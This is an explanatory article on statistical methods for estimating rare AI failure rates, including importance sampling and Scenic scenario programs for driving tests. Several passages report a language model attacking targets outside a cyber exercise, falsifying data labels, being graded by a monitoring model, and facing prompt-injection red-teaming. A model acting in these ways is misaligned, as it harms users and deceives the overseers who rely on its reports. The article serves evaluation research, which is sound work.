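# Estimating How Often AI Systems Fail from Weighted Samples of Test Scenarios

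## What a failure rate is and why counting failures is not enough

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails when situations occur as often as they do in actual use. For a self-driving car, this might be the chance of a fatal crash per mile, and for a chatbot, the chance of a dangerous answer per message. Good systems have low failure rates, which are hard to measure because a tester may have to run millions of ordinary tests to see a failure. One family of methods reduces the number of tests needed. The tester writes a program that generates random test situations (Scenic is a language made for this), draws dangerous situations more often than they would occur in use, and multiplies each result by an importance weight that corrects for the oversampling. Engineers developed these methods for simulated cars and aircraft, and researchers have recently applied them to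 language models.

### The definition

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the failure rate as an expectation:

p = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ]

Here x stands for everything in the environment that varies from run to run, such as the movements of other cars. The simulation f turns x into a course of events. ψ is the safety property, for instance that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the course of events violates the property and 0 when it doesn't, so its average is the probability of a failure.

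In this formula, only x is random, because the survey holds the system fixed. But a language model usually gives different answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. If q(x) is the probability that the system fails in situation x, the failure rate is p = E[q(x)], the average of q over situations. The failure rate then depends on three things: the target distribution, which gives each situation its probability; the system, whose behaviour in a situation may be random; and the failure event, which is the set of outcomes that count as failure. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, has to recognise those outcomes.

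Changing any one of them can change the failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute put Astra into simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard to solve and checked whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The same model's rate fell from 12% to 0.4% because the situations were different.

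A failure rate depends just as much on which event counts as a failure. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, with Astra producing the final turn of each. A monitoring model then graded the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, at severity 3 or above on 0.063%, and at severity 4 on none. A misbehaviour rate quoted from this exercise is therefore unclear unless it comes with the severity levels it covers.

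### Two sources of randomness

Chance enters twice, once in the situation that arises and once in what the system does there. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separate the two with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, it reads:

p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]

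The left side is the variance of a single test run. On the right, Var[q(x)] measures how much the chance of failure varies across situations, and the other term measures how unpredictable the system is within a situation.

Imagine two chatbots that both fail once in a million messages. Chatbot A gives a harmful answer to one message in a million, every time it receives that message, and never to anything else. Chatbot B gives a harmful answer to any message whatever with probability one in a million. A count of failures over fresh messages can't tell them apart, but the two call for different tests. With n messages and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

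Var[q(x)]/n + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]/(nk)

and only the second term shrinks as k grows. For chatbot A that term is zero, so repeated answers are wasted effort and the tester needs new messages. For chatbot B a repeated message is as good as a new one.

Real systems lie somewhere in between. Wang compared pairs of language models on the same benchmark questions and found that variation in a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers is worthwhile. But that result is about ordinary benchmark scores, and a failure confined to a few odd situations would behave more like chatbot A.

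Methods for estimating rare failures differ in the same way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how q(x) varies from query to query, especially how large its highest values become as the number of queries grows. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mostly holds the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model fails on it, but even a precise estimate for one prompt does not give the failure rate across a population of prompts.

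### What plain counting costs

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo: draw n situations from the target distribution, run the system once in each, count the failures and divide by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals p. Its standard error, relative to p itself, is

√( (1 − p) / (np) )

In *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, a study of breakdowns in wireless networks, López and Azarbahram (2026) give the square of this expression and conclude that the number of runs must grow in proportion to 1/p. If the true rate is one in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, setting the expression to 0.1 gives n = (1 − p)/(0.01p), or about 100 million runs.

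That figure also follows from the expected number of failures, np. For small p, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of that number. An error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred failures, however rare they are, and the other 99,999,900 runs are needed only to find them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a probability of one in 100,000 takes around a million samples to measure. That many samples yields about ten failures and a relative error near 32%, which is enough to estimate the order of magnitude but little more.

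Rates this low matter because people use these systems so often. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. A developer can test a model thoroughly by ordinary standards, see no failures, and still release one that fails more than once a minute on average.

### When the count is zero

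A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. A rule of thumb from medicine, which statisticians call the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n independent runs with no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the largest p that still leaves this chance at 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the solution close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30. At 30 runs, the rule gives 10% and the full calculation gives 9.5%.

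The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. Drug regulators use it to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that such a side effect can be listed as more frequent than it really is. For AI systems, the more common mistake is to underestimate the rate by assuming that zero observed failures means a failure rate of zero. Ten thousand test messages without a failure are still consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 750,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume.

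The best-known example comes from self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, by the rule of three with p = 1.09 in 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

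That is the favourable case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. When they made this calculation, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.014, so having none was almost no evidence about fatal crashes.

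The argument had been made before. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, complained that the article version overlooks two aerospace predecessors nearly 25 years older, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the paper dated because others have since explored the limits of such a calculation. One limit is that the formula assumes a constant failure rate, but a developer that updates the software halfway through the 275 million miles has changed the system under test. If anything, this limit strengthens the case against test-driving.

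The same arithmetic applies to the zeros that developers now publish for language models. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI measured a rate of 0.0% for Astra on destructive actions, service disruption, weakening security and circumventing restrictions. These figures are for the model without its default policy, which lists when it must ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, which should make the model more careful, the rate of service disruption was 0.3%. The 0.0% for service disruption without the policy probably reflects a limited number of runs more than any inability to disrupt a service.

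In a separate test, Astra made no attempt to bypass Auto-review, a second model that checks its commands. Reichherzer and colleagues cite this result and object that "zero is not a rate". In their own example, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens securely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures before or after fine-tuning, so the rule of three gives both versions the same upper limit of 0.15% and can't show whether the training helped. Telling the two rates apart by counting took a few hundred thousand runs.

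Another result in the system card shows how easily a short test can miss failures. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Similarly, the 54,218 replayed Codex tasks produced no severity 4 cases, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 55 per million tasks. OpenAI writes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

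### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

If failures are so rare, a tester may prefer to search for them. People who test language models call this red-teaming, and engineers who test vehicles call it falsification. Corso and colleagues formally distinguish three tasks: finding any x that makes the system violate the safety property (falsification), finding the violating x with the highest probability (most-likely-failure analysis), and estimating the total probability of all violating x (estimation).

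Falsification costs much less than estimating a failure rate, and it is often the better use of money for a developer who wants to repair the system, since one counterexample proves that the property doesn't hold and gives the engineers something to fix. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens, which may be daily or never outside the test. Even finding the most likely failure doesn't give the overall failure rate, because that failure may have a probability of one in a billion while ten thousand slightly less likely ones add up to a serious risk. Search methods also tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

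Red-teaming results often come as percentages, which makes them look like failure rates. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 curated attacks on Astra, each meant to slip malicious instructions into material the model reads, and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same attacks, so the comparison is informative. But the 8.5% can't predict how often users will suffer such an attack, because it is an average over attacks that testers picked for their difficulty, and nobody knows how often real attackers send them. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its own benchmarks of hard conversations are not representative of average production traffic. To turn results from a deliberately hard test into a failure rate, the tester needs the probability of each situation under both the target distribution and the test.

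### From a test to deployment

An estimate describes deployment only if four conditions hold. The target distribution has to match what users will bring, and OpenAI cautions that its replayed Codex tasks come from its own staff, whose work differs from that of outside customers. The simulator has to elicit the same behaviour as real use, but in the replay a language model made up the responses of the tools that Astra called. The sampling has to produce enough failures to count or weight. Finally, the grader has to recognise failures, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* has reviewers ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they draw any conclusion from a count of zero.

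The formula for the relative error accounts only for sampling error. For a failure rate of one in a million, a hundred million runs reduce that error to 10%, but they don't reduce the error from mistakes in the target distribution, the simulator or the grader.

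## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes

More runs can't correct a mistaken target distribution, so it helps to write the distribution as a scenario program, which other people can inspect and change. The programmer makes some values random and forbids some combinations of them, and these choices determine how probable each test situation is. Fremont, Yue and colleagues introduced the Scenic language for training and testing the vision systems of self-driving cars (*Scenic*, 2019). Engineers have since applied it to a Boeing aircraft navigation system and the Apollo driving platform (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, *Scenic*, 2022).

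### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a tester wants to know how a car copes with a pedestrian who walks into the road ahead of it. In the current version of the language, a program for this could read:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior StepOut(limit):
    while (distance from self to ego) > limit:
        wait
    speed = Range(1, 2)
    while True:
        take SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

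ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()

trigger = Range(10, 30)
new Pedestrian offset by (Range(3, 6), 40),
    facing 90 deg relative to ego,
    with behavior StepOut(trigger)

require (distance to intersection) > 80
require[0.5] trigger < 12
terminate after 20 seconds
```

The first line loads a driving library, which contains the road map and classes of object such as `Car` and `Pedestrian`. The line beginning with `ego` creates the car under test. `FollowLaneBehavior` is a simple driver from the library, which a tester would replace with the real driving system. The `ego` line doesn't specify a position, so Scenic uses the class's default, which places the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. The default heading depends on the position, and Scenic works out the order in which to evaluate such dependencies, according to its *Statements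 Reference*.

Phrases like `offset by` and `facing` are specifiers, which set an object's properties and override its defaults. Here they put the pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the car and 3 to 6 metres to its right, turned towards the road. `Range(3, 6)` makes every distance in that interval equally likely. Specifiers can also depend on each other. If a program places a car half a metre to the left of the kerb, the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on its model. If the program randomly selects a bus as the model, the centre is further from the kerb.

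A name such as `trigger` stands for a single draw, however often the program uses it. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a number x drawn between 0 and 1. The point (x, x) always lies on the diagonal of a square because both coordinates come from the same draw.

The first `require` line is a hard requirement, which every scene must meet. It comes from a tutorial for CARLA, a driving simulator, and keeps the car more than 80 metres from any intersection. Scenic itself also requires objects to lie inside the workspace, not overlap, and be visible from the ego car, although an author can switch off the visibility requirement. The number in `require[0.5]` makes the second line a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores. An author might add it to make sure enough pedestrians step out when the car is less than 12 metres away.

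### From a scene to a simulation

The objects and their starting properties make up the scene, and behaviours define how the objects act over time in the simulation. At each time step, Scenic collects actions from the behaviours, passes them to the simulator, runs it for one step and reads back where everything is. In `StepOut`, the pedestrian waits until the car is within the trigger distance and then starts walking. One behaviour can also interrupt another. For example, a car following its lane can be made to brake whenever it comes within 5 metres of an object.

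Scenic draws `trigger` along with the rest of the scene, but it draws the walking speed during the simulation, because that line is inside a behaviour. Fremont and colleagues give the example of a car that reacts to pedestrians within a certain distance. It draws this distance once, when the simulation starts, and a new braking strength at every step in which it brakes. A run can therefore contain many more random draws than its scene, and their number can depend on what happens. The probability of the whole run is the product

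P(scene) × P(step 1 | scene) × P(step 2 | scene, step 1) × …

Outside behaviours, an `if` in Scenic can't depend on a random value, so every scene from a given program involves draws of the same list of random variables.

### Drawing, checking and redrawing

Scenic's *Scene Generation*, a page of the language's documentation, sets out how the software produces one scene:

1. Decide which soft requirements to enforce.
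2. Get values for any external parameters, which another program supplies.
3. Draw a value for every other random expression and work out the objects' properties.
4. Check the built-in requirements and the author's own. If one fails, discard the draws and go back to step 2.

This method, called rejection sampling, works with requirements of any complexity and samples from exactly the intended distribution, but it may need many attempts. The loop would run forever if no scene could meet the requirements, so by default Scenic stops after a set number of attempts. In the 2019 experiments, all reasonable scenarios needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Most rejections take little time because the simulator starts only after a scene has passed.

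Scenic also reduces the number of attempts by pruning, or removing positions that could never pass. A car that must lie entirely on the road can't have its centre at the road's edge, so Scenic draws the centre from a smaller region. If a program requires two cars to stand at a certain angle and within a certain distance of each other, Scenic drops any stretch of road that has no suitably angled stretch nearby. A third check finds roads too narrow for the whole arrangement and keeps only the parts close enough to another road. In the 2019 tests, pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more. Pruning doesn't change the distribution, because it removes only scenes that step 4 would reject.

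### The density and its constant

Let x stand for all the random choices in a scene, f(x) for the density with which Scenic draws them, and A for the set of choices that meet the requirements. Leave soft requirements aside for the moment. A single attempt then passes with probability

Z = ∫_A f(x) dx

The chance that the first k − 1 attempts fail and the next one lands in some part S of A is (1 − Z)^(k−1) ∫_S f(x) dx. Adding this up over all k gives ∫_S f(x) dx / Z, so the density of the scenes that come out is

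g(x) = f(x) · 1{x ∈ A} / Z

If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, then Z is 0.5 and the density is 2 on the upper half of the interval. More generally, if one permitted scene was twice as likely as another before the check, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

The density f is usually easy to write down. In the pedestrian program, apart from incidental choices such as the car's colour, it is 1/a × 1/3 × 1/20, where a is the area of road on the map and the other two factors come from the ranges for the pedestrian's position and the trigger distance. Z is harder to calculate because it depends on how much of the road lies more than 80 metres from an intersection and how often the point 40 metres ahead is a permitted and visible place for a pedestrian. There is rarely a formula for this, so Z is usually unknown.

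A tester can estimate Z as the share of attempts that pass. If about one attempt in 300 passes, generating 10,000 scenes takes about 3 million attempts and gives Z with a relative error of about 1%. If Scenic has pruned the area from which it draws positions to 40% of the original, the share that passes is Z/0.4, so the tester has to multiply it by 0.4 to recover Z. The tester uses Z to calculate weights between two programs, but doesn't need it to count failures among a program's own scenes.

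A Scenic program can also place requirements on what happens during a simulation. Rejecting a run then uses up simulation time, and Z can depend on how the system under test behaves, so a software update may change the distribution of the runs that remain.

Soft requirements change the density, and how they change it depends on a detail of the procedure. Suppose that a program enforces condition B with probability p, and that a share b of the scenes in A would satisfy B anyway. In the documented procedure, Scenic decides whether to enforce B in step 1 and returns only to step 2 after a rejection, so it doesn't redraw that decision. The result is a mixture:

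g(x) = p · f(x) · 1{x ∈ A and B} / (bZ) + (1 − p) · f(x) · 1{x ∈ A} / Z

The probability that a scene satisfies B is then p + (1 − p)b. In the pedestrian program, a tenth of the trigger distances between 10 and 30 metres are below 12 metres, so b is 0.1. In the finished scenes, 55% have a trigger distance below 12 metres.

The formal semantics in an appendix to the 2019 paper differs from the documented procedure. Each attempt includes a new decision about whether to enforce B, and a rejection discards that decision with the rest of the attempt. Attempts that enforce B are rejected more often, so most of the accepted scenes come from attempts that did not enforce it. The probability of B becomes b / (1 − p(1 − b)), which is only 18% in the example. Fremont and colleagues write that the condition will hold with probability at least p. This is true of the documented procedure, but under the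 formal semantics it is false whenever b is below p/(1 + p). A tester who used the density from the 2019 appendix would calculate wrong weights for scenes that the current software generates.

### The 2019 car-detection study

The first large application of Scenic was a test of SqueezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in images and draws a box around each. Fremont and colleagues wrote programs for scenes with one to four cars, all facing within 10° of the road's direction, and rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They trained the network on 1,000 images from each program and tested it on 50 more from each. They also made two test sets by fixing the time and weather in the same programs, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain.

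Precision, the share of the network's boxes that matched a real car, was 83.1% on the general test set, 85.7% at sunny noon and 72.8% on rainy nights. Recall, the share of cars that the network found, changed little (92.6%, 94.3% and 92.8%), so rain and darkness mostly added false boxes.

Another experiment used Scenic to improve training data. The researchers took 5,000 images from an existing collection and replaced 250 of them with scenes in which one car partly hides another. Across eight training runs, average precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, while precision on the original kind of image stayed at about 73%. The researchers had made a hard case more common than it was in the original data, as a proposal distribution does, but they didn't need to correct for this in training.

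The researchers chose the conditions for these tests, so the accuracies don't show how often the network would err on real roads. If every image showed either a sunny noon or a rainy night, average precision would be about 79% with half of the images from rainy nights and 85% with one in twenty from rainy nights. The researchers didn't try to find the right proportion.

Only some of the probabilities in its programs came from real data. The default colours followed statistics on real cars, but each of the 13 car models was equally likely. The researchers also removed some images by hand because an imperfect map had put cars on pavements and central reservations. The code doesn't include this filtering, so the program's density is not exactly that of the remaining images.

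### Ranges of convenience and fitted probabilities

An engineer who writes `Range(10, 30)` usually means that distances between 10 and 30 metres are worth testing. Scenic samples uniformly from this range, so all distances within it are equally likely and no others occur. A distribution chosen for convenience in this way is good enough for finding faults, but its probabilities are not based on how often those distances occur in traffic.

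Suppose the car under test hits every pedestrian who steps out less than 12 metres ahead and nobody else. Without the soft requirement, the pedestrian program gives this car a failure rate of 10%. Widening the range to `Range(10, 50)` halves the rate to 5%. With the original range and the soft requirement, the rate is 55%. To choose between these figures, the tester would need data on how far ahead of cars pedestrians really step out.

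Default values need the same scrutiny. Placing cars uniformly at random on the road puts as many, on average, on a quiet street as on a busy one of the same area. Even if every probability in the program were correct, the result would be a failure rate per encounter of this kind. If a car failed in 10% of such encounters and had one every 100,000 miles, it would fail in them once per million miles on average, but sampling from the program can estimate only the first number.

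Scenic allows fitted probabilities, and Fremont and colleagues mention learning the distribution of the gap between two cars from data as a possible use. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, provides Scenic programs for testing driving systems against 19 rules, which range from avoiding collisions to keeping in lane. Its example program sets ranges of 7 to 10 for the other car's speed, 0.5 to 1 for braking strength and 10 to 20 for safety distance. It picks the intersection, lane and manoeuvre with equal probability. But these round numbers and equal probabilities show no sign of having been fitted to traffic data.

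The ranges don't fix a distribution. The program writes them as `VerifaiRange`, which makes them external parameters whose values come from a separate testing tool called VerifAI. Fremont and colleagues explain that the tool may shift its choices towards values that tend to cause failures, so the distribution need not stay fixed.

Chang and colleagues also chose the scenarios without regard to frequency. They listed 1,616 combinations of manoeuvres and positions without a pedestrian and 3,232 with one, then selected 100 from each list to cover the possibilities as evenly as they could. They based another 27 scenarios on Californian reports of collisions involving self-driving cars. For each scenario, a search algorithm tried 30 sets of values, using earlier results to guide its search for violations.

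Between 76.6% and 99.3% of these simulations included at least one rule violation, depending on the driving system and the group of scenarios. The search steered towards violations, and straying from the lane counts as much as a collision, so these percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates. The design makes sense for exposing faults, which is the benchmark's purpose.

Other scenario languages also leave the probabilities largely to the user. Many engineers call a description that gives ranges for its parameters a "logical scenario", and treat probability distributions over those ranges as optional. In the XML form of the industry standard ASAM OpenSCENARIO, a user can attach distributions, such as a normal distribution or a histogram, to the parameters. The newer DSL form describes a scenario mainly through constraints and leaves the choice among the permitted values to the software.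 Constraints alone don't define a density, so two tools could produce different failure rates from the same file.

### From samples to guarantees

Once a program does fix a distribution, samples from it can support precise statistical statements, whether its probabilities are realistic or not. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that computes a lower bound on the probability that a system satisfies a safety property. They call a procedure sound at confidence c if

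P[ bound ≤ true probability ] ≥ c

Over many repetitions of the whole test, at least a share c of the bounds would then be correct. The basic procedure runs n independent simulations, counts the k that satisfy the property, and takes the lowest probability of success at which k or more successes would still have a chance of at least 1 − c. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. When every run passes, the calculation is the same one used to derive the rule of three.

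The tool needs fewer simulations because it combines tests with proofs. In one example, an emergency braking system estimates the distance to the car ahead as the median of three sensor readings. The makers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be too. Vin and colleagues proved this step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof covered 35% of the scenes, and the tool ran all its simulations on the other 65%.

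After 8 hours, the tool could guarantee that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence. The tool's results mean failure rates of at most 5.41% for the car and 0.19% for the drone, and these limits are still thousands of times higher than one in a million.

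These guarantees assume that the simulations are independent of each other, as are the pieces of evidence, and that the sensors meet their specifications. Vin and colleagues say the result applies to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between it and the real system for later work. The bound depends on the distribution in the program. If the program generated more rain, the laser's guarantee would apply less often, the proof would cover fewer scenes, and the failures found in simulation would affect the bound more.

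In a later paper, *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of simulations needed by reusing them. Statistical model checking means estimating from sampled runs the probability that a system satisfies a formal property. They study routes made up of straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves. They simulate each type of section separately, 1,000 times, and calculate the result for a whole route from these runs.

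The difficulty is that a car coming off a straight road may enter an intersection at a different speed or angle from one that starts there. Pomalapally and colleagues therefore give each intersection run an importance weight:

(density of its starting state among cars leaving the straight road) / (density of that state among the starting states used for the intersection)

Neither density is known, so the method estimates both by smoothing the simulated data. It assumes that a car's next move depends only on the current state and that the two sets of states overlap.

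The method was checked against 1,000 direct simulations of each route, for seven routes and four properties. Most of the 28 estimates were close. The largest gap was 0.4262 against 0.3100, which the paper attributes to starting states that didn't match well where one section meets the next.

Some of the smaller gaps matter more for failure rates. One property requires that the car never crawl for more than three consecutive steps. On a straight road followed by one randomly chosen section, the car satisfied it with probability 0.9800 in direct simulation and 0.9584 according to the weighted estimate. These probabilities correspond to failure rates of 2.0% and 4.2%, and chance in the 1,000 direct runs can't explain a difference that large.

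In 15 minutes, the method collected 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, and its results deviated from the reference values by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. When both had the same total computing time for each route, they performed almost equally well, so the advantage came from reusing runs across many routes.

The weighted estimate also lacks a guarantee like ScenicProver's. Pomalapally and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality for choosing the number of runs, but it applies to a plain proportion and doesn't cover errors in the estimated densities. A tester who writes both scenario programs can avoid these errors, because the tester then knows the densities of the programs' scenes except for the constants Z.

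## How importance weights correct for biased sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate under the target distribution using runs drawn from a proposal distribution that produces more failures. A scene twice as likely under the proposal as under the target gets a weight of one half. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method's use for small probabilities back to Kahn's work on nuclear shielding in 1950.

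### The identity and its condition

Let t(x) be the density of situation x under the target distribution and s(x) its density under the proposal. As before, q(x) is the chance that the system fails in x, and p is the failure rate. The importance weight is w(x) = t(x)/s(x). The tester draws n situations from the proposal, runs the system once in each, and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. The average of a single term is

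E[w(x)F] = ∫ s(x) · (t(x)/s(x)) · q(x) dx
= ∫ t(x) q(x) dx = p

Since every term averages p, so does p̂. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any number of runs, even one.

The cancellation only works where s(x) > 0, because a situation with s(x) = 0 never appears in the sample and the first integral omits it. The exact condition is that s(x) > 0 wherever t(x)q(x) > 0. The proposal must give positive probability to every failure that has positive probability under the target, but it may skip situations that can't fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state the condition in this form for language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) require their proposal to be able to produce every output that the target model can produce, harmful or not. This is stricter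 than necessary but easier to check, because testers rarely know in advance which situations can't fail.

The proof holds for any kind of x, including a scene, a whole simulated run or a language model's answer. Up to a constant, the density of a Scenic run is a product with one factor for each random choice, so the weight is a ratio of two such products, and the factors for choices that both distributions make in the same way cancel. If the tester changes only how scenes are drawn, and not the behaviours, the simulator or the system, the weight of a run is the weight of its scene.

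### The ideal proposal

Suppose first that x settles the outcome, so that each situation either always fails or never does. The best proposal is then the target distribution conditioned on failure:

s*(x) = t(x) · 1{x fails} / p

Every draw from s* is a failure with weight t(x)/s*(x) = p. All the terms in the estimate therefore equal p, so the variance is zero and a single run would be enough.

Nobody can use this proposal directly to estimate the failure probability p, because its normalising constant is p itself, as Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling*. A tester could draw from s* by running the system under the target distribution and keeping only the runs that fail, but their common weight would still be the unknown p. Algorithms that search for a good proposal can still try to approximate s*, because the tester can evaluate t(x) · 1{x fails} for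 any situation by running it once.

Zero variance also requires control over all the randomness, including the system's own. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, studied simulators, such as one for wind turbines, that give different results from the same input. If the tester can reweight only the inputs, the best proposal is proportional to t(x)√q(x), and the variance of a single weighted run can't fall below

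(E[√q(x)])² − p²

where the average is over the target distribution. Because of the square root, a scene that fails a hundred times as often as another gets only ten times the boost.

The two chatbots from the first section are the extreme cases. Chatbot A always fails on one message in a million and never on the others, so √q(x) equals q(x) and the minimum variance is zero. Chatbot B fails on any message with probability one in a million, so the minimum is p − p², the same variance as plain Monte Carlo. Choosing messages differently can't reduce the variance below that for chatbot B. The tester would have to make the harmful answers themselves more likely and weight those answers to correct for it.

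### Scarce failures and unequal weights

Real proposals fall short of the ideal in two ways, and Yang and colleagues separate them in a formula for the variance. Let r be the probability that a run drawn from the proposal fails. The average weight among failures is then p/r, since r times that average has to equal p. Let D be the variance of the weights among failures, divided by the square of their average. The mean of w²F is r · (p/r)² · (1 + D), and subtracting p² gives

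Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

The first term measures how scarce failures are in the sample, and the second measures how unequal their weights are. Under plain Monte Carlo, r = p and D = 0, which gives the relative error from the first section. The ideal proposal has r = 1 and D = 0. D is small when the proposal has good coverage, meaning that each way of failing makes up about the same share of failures in the sample as under the target.

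Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, and the system fails in 2% of hard scenes and never in ordinary ones. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 5 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the tester instead draws half the samples from hard scenes, each hard scene gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. One run in a hundred fails, and all the failures have the same weight, so r is 0.01 and D is 0. The bracket in the formula equals 99, compared with 49,999 for plain Monte Carlo. The variance is therefore 505 times smaller, and about 9,900 runs are enough for the same relative error.

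This gain depends on ordinary scenes never failing. If they fail 1 time in 100,000, the true rate rises from 2 to 3 in 100,000. The frequency of failures in the sample, r, barely changes, from 0.01 to 0.010005. But ordinary scenes now account for a third of the failures under the target and only one in 2,001 of the failures in the sample. Each ordinary failure has 999 times the weight of a failure in a hard scene. D rises from 0 to about 221, so the dispersion term rises to about 22,100, while the scarcity term is still 99. The two terms add up to about 22,200, compared with 33,343 for plain Monte Carlo, so the gain has shrunk to 1.5-fold. A test of 10,000 runs would usually contain none of the ordinary failures, so the tester might not notice.

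Other splits change the result as follows. A gain of 40 means that the variance is 40 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo.

| Share of samples from hard scenes | Gain if ordinary scenes never fail | Gain if they fail 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 505 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1,010 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 1,020 | none; misses a third of the failure rate |

Chen and Choe's formula gives about 4% as the best share for the last column, and even that share gains less than threefold. To do better, the tester would have to find out which ordinary scenes fail. Raising the share from 50% to 99% doubles the gain if the tester is right about ordinary scenes, but makes the variance 50 times larger if the tester is wrong.

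### Weights between two scenario programs

Suppose now that the tester has written two Scenic programs, one for the target distribution and one for the proposal. Each has a density for its random choices, f_t or f_s, and a probability that an attempt passes its requirements, Z_t or Z_s. The density of a finished scene is f/Z, so for any scene that both programs permit, the weight is

w(x) = f_t(x)/f_s(x) × Z_s/Z_t

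A scene that breaks one of the target program's requirements gets a weight of zero. It wastes a run but does no other harm.

The second factor is easy to forget. If one attempt in 300 passes in the target program and one in 100 passes in the proposal, the factor is 3, and leaving it out makes the estimated failure rate a third of what it should be. *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues, 2019) reports the same omission in PyProb, a software package that calculates weights for programs with random choices.

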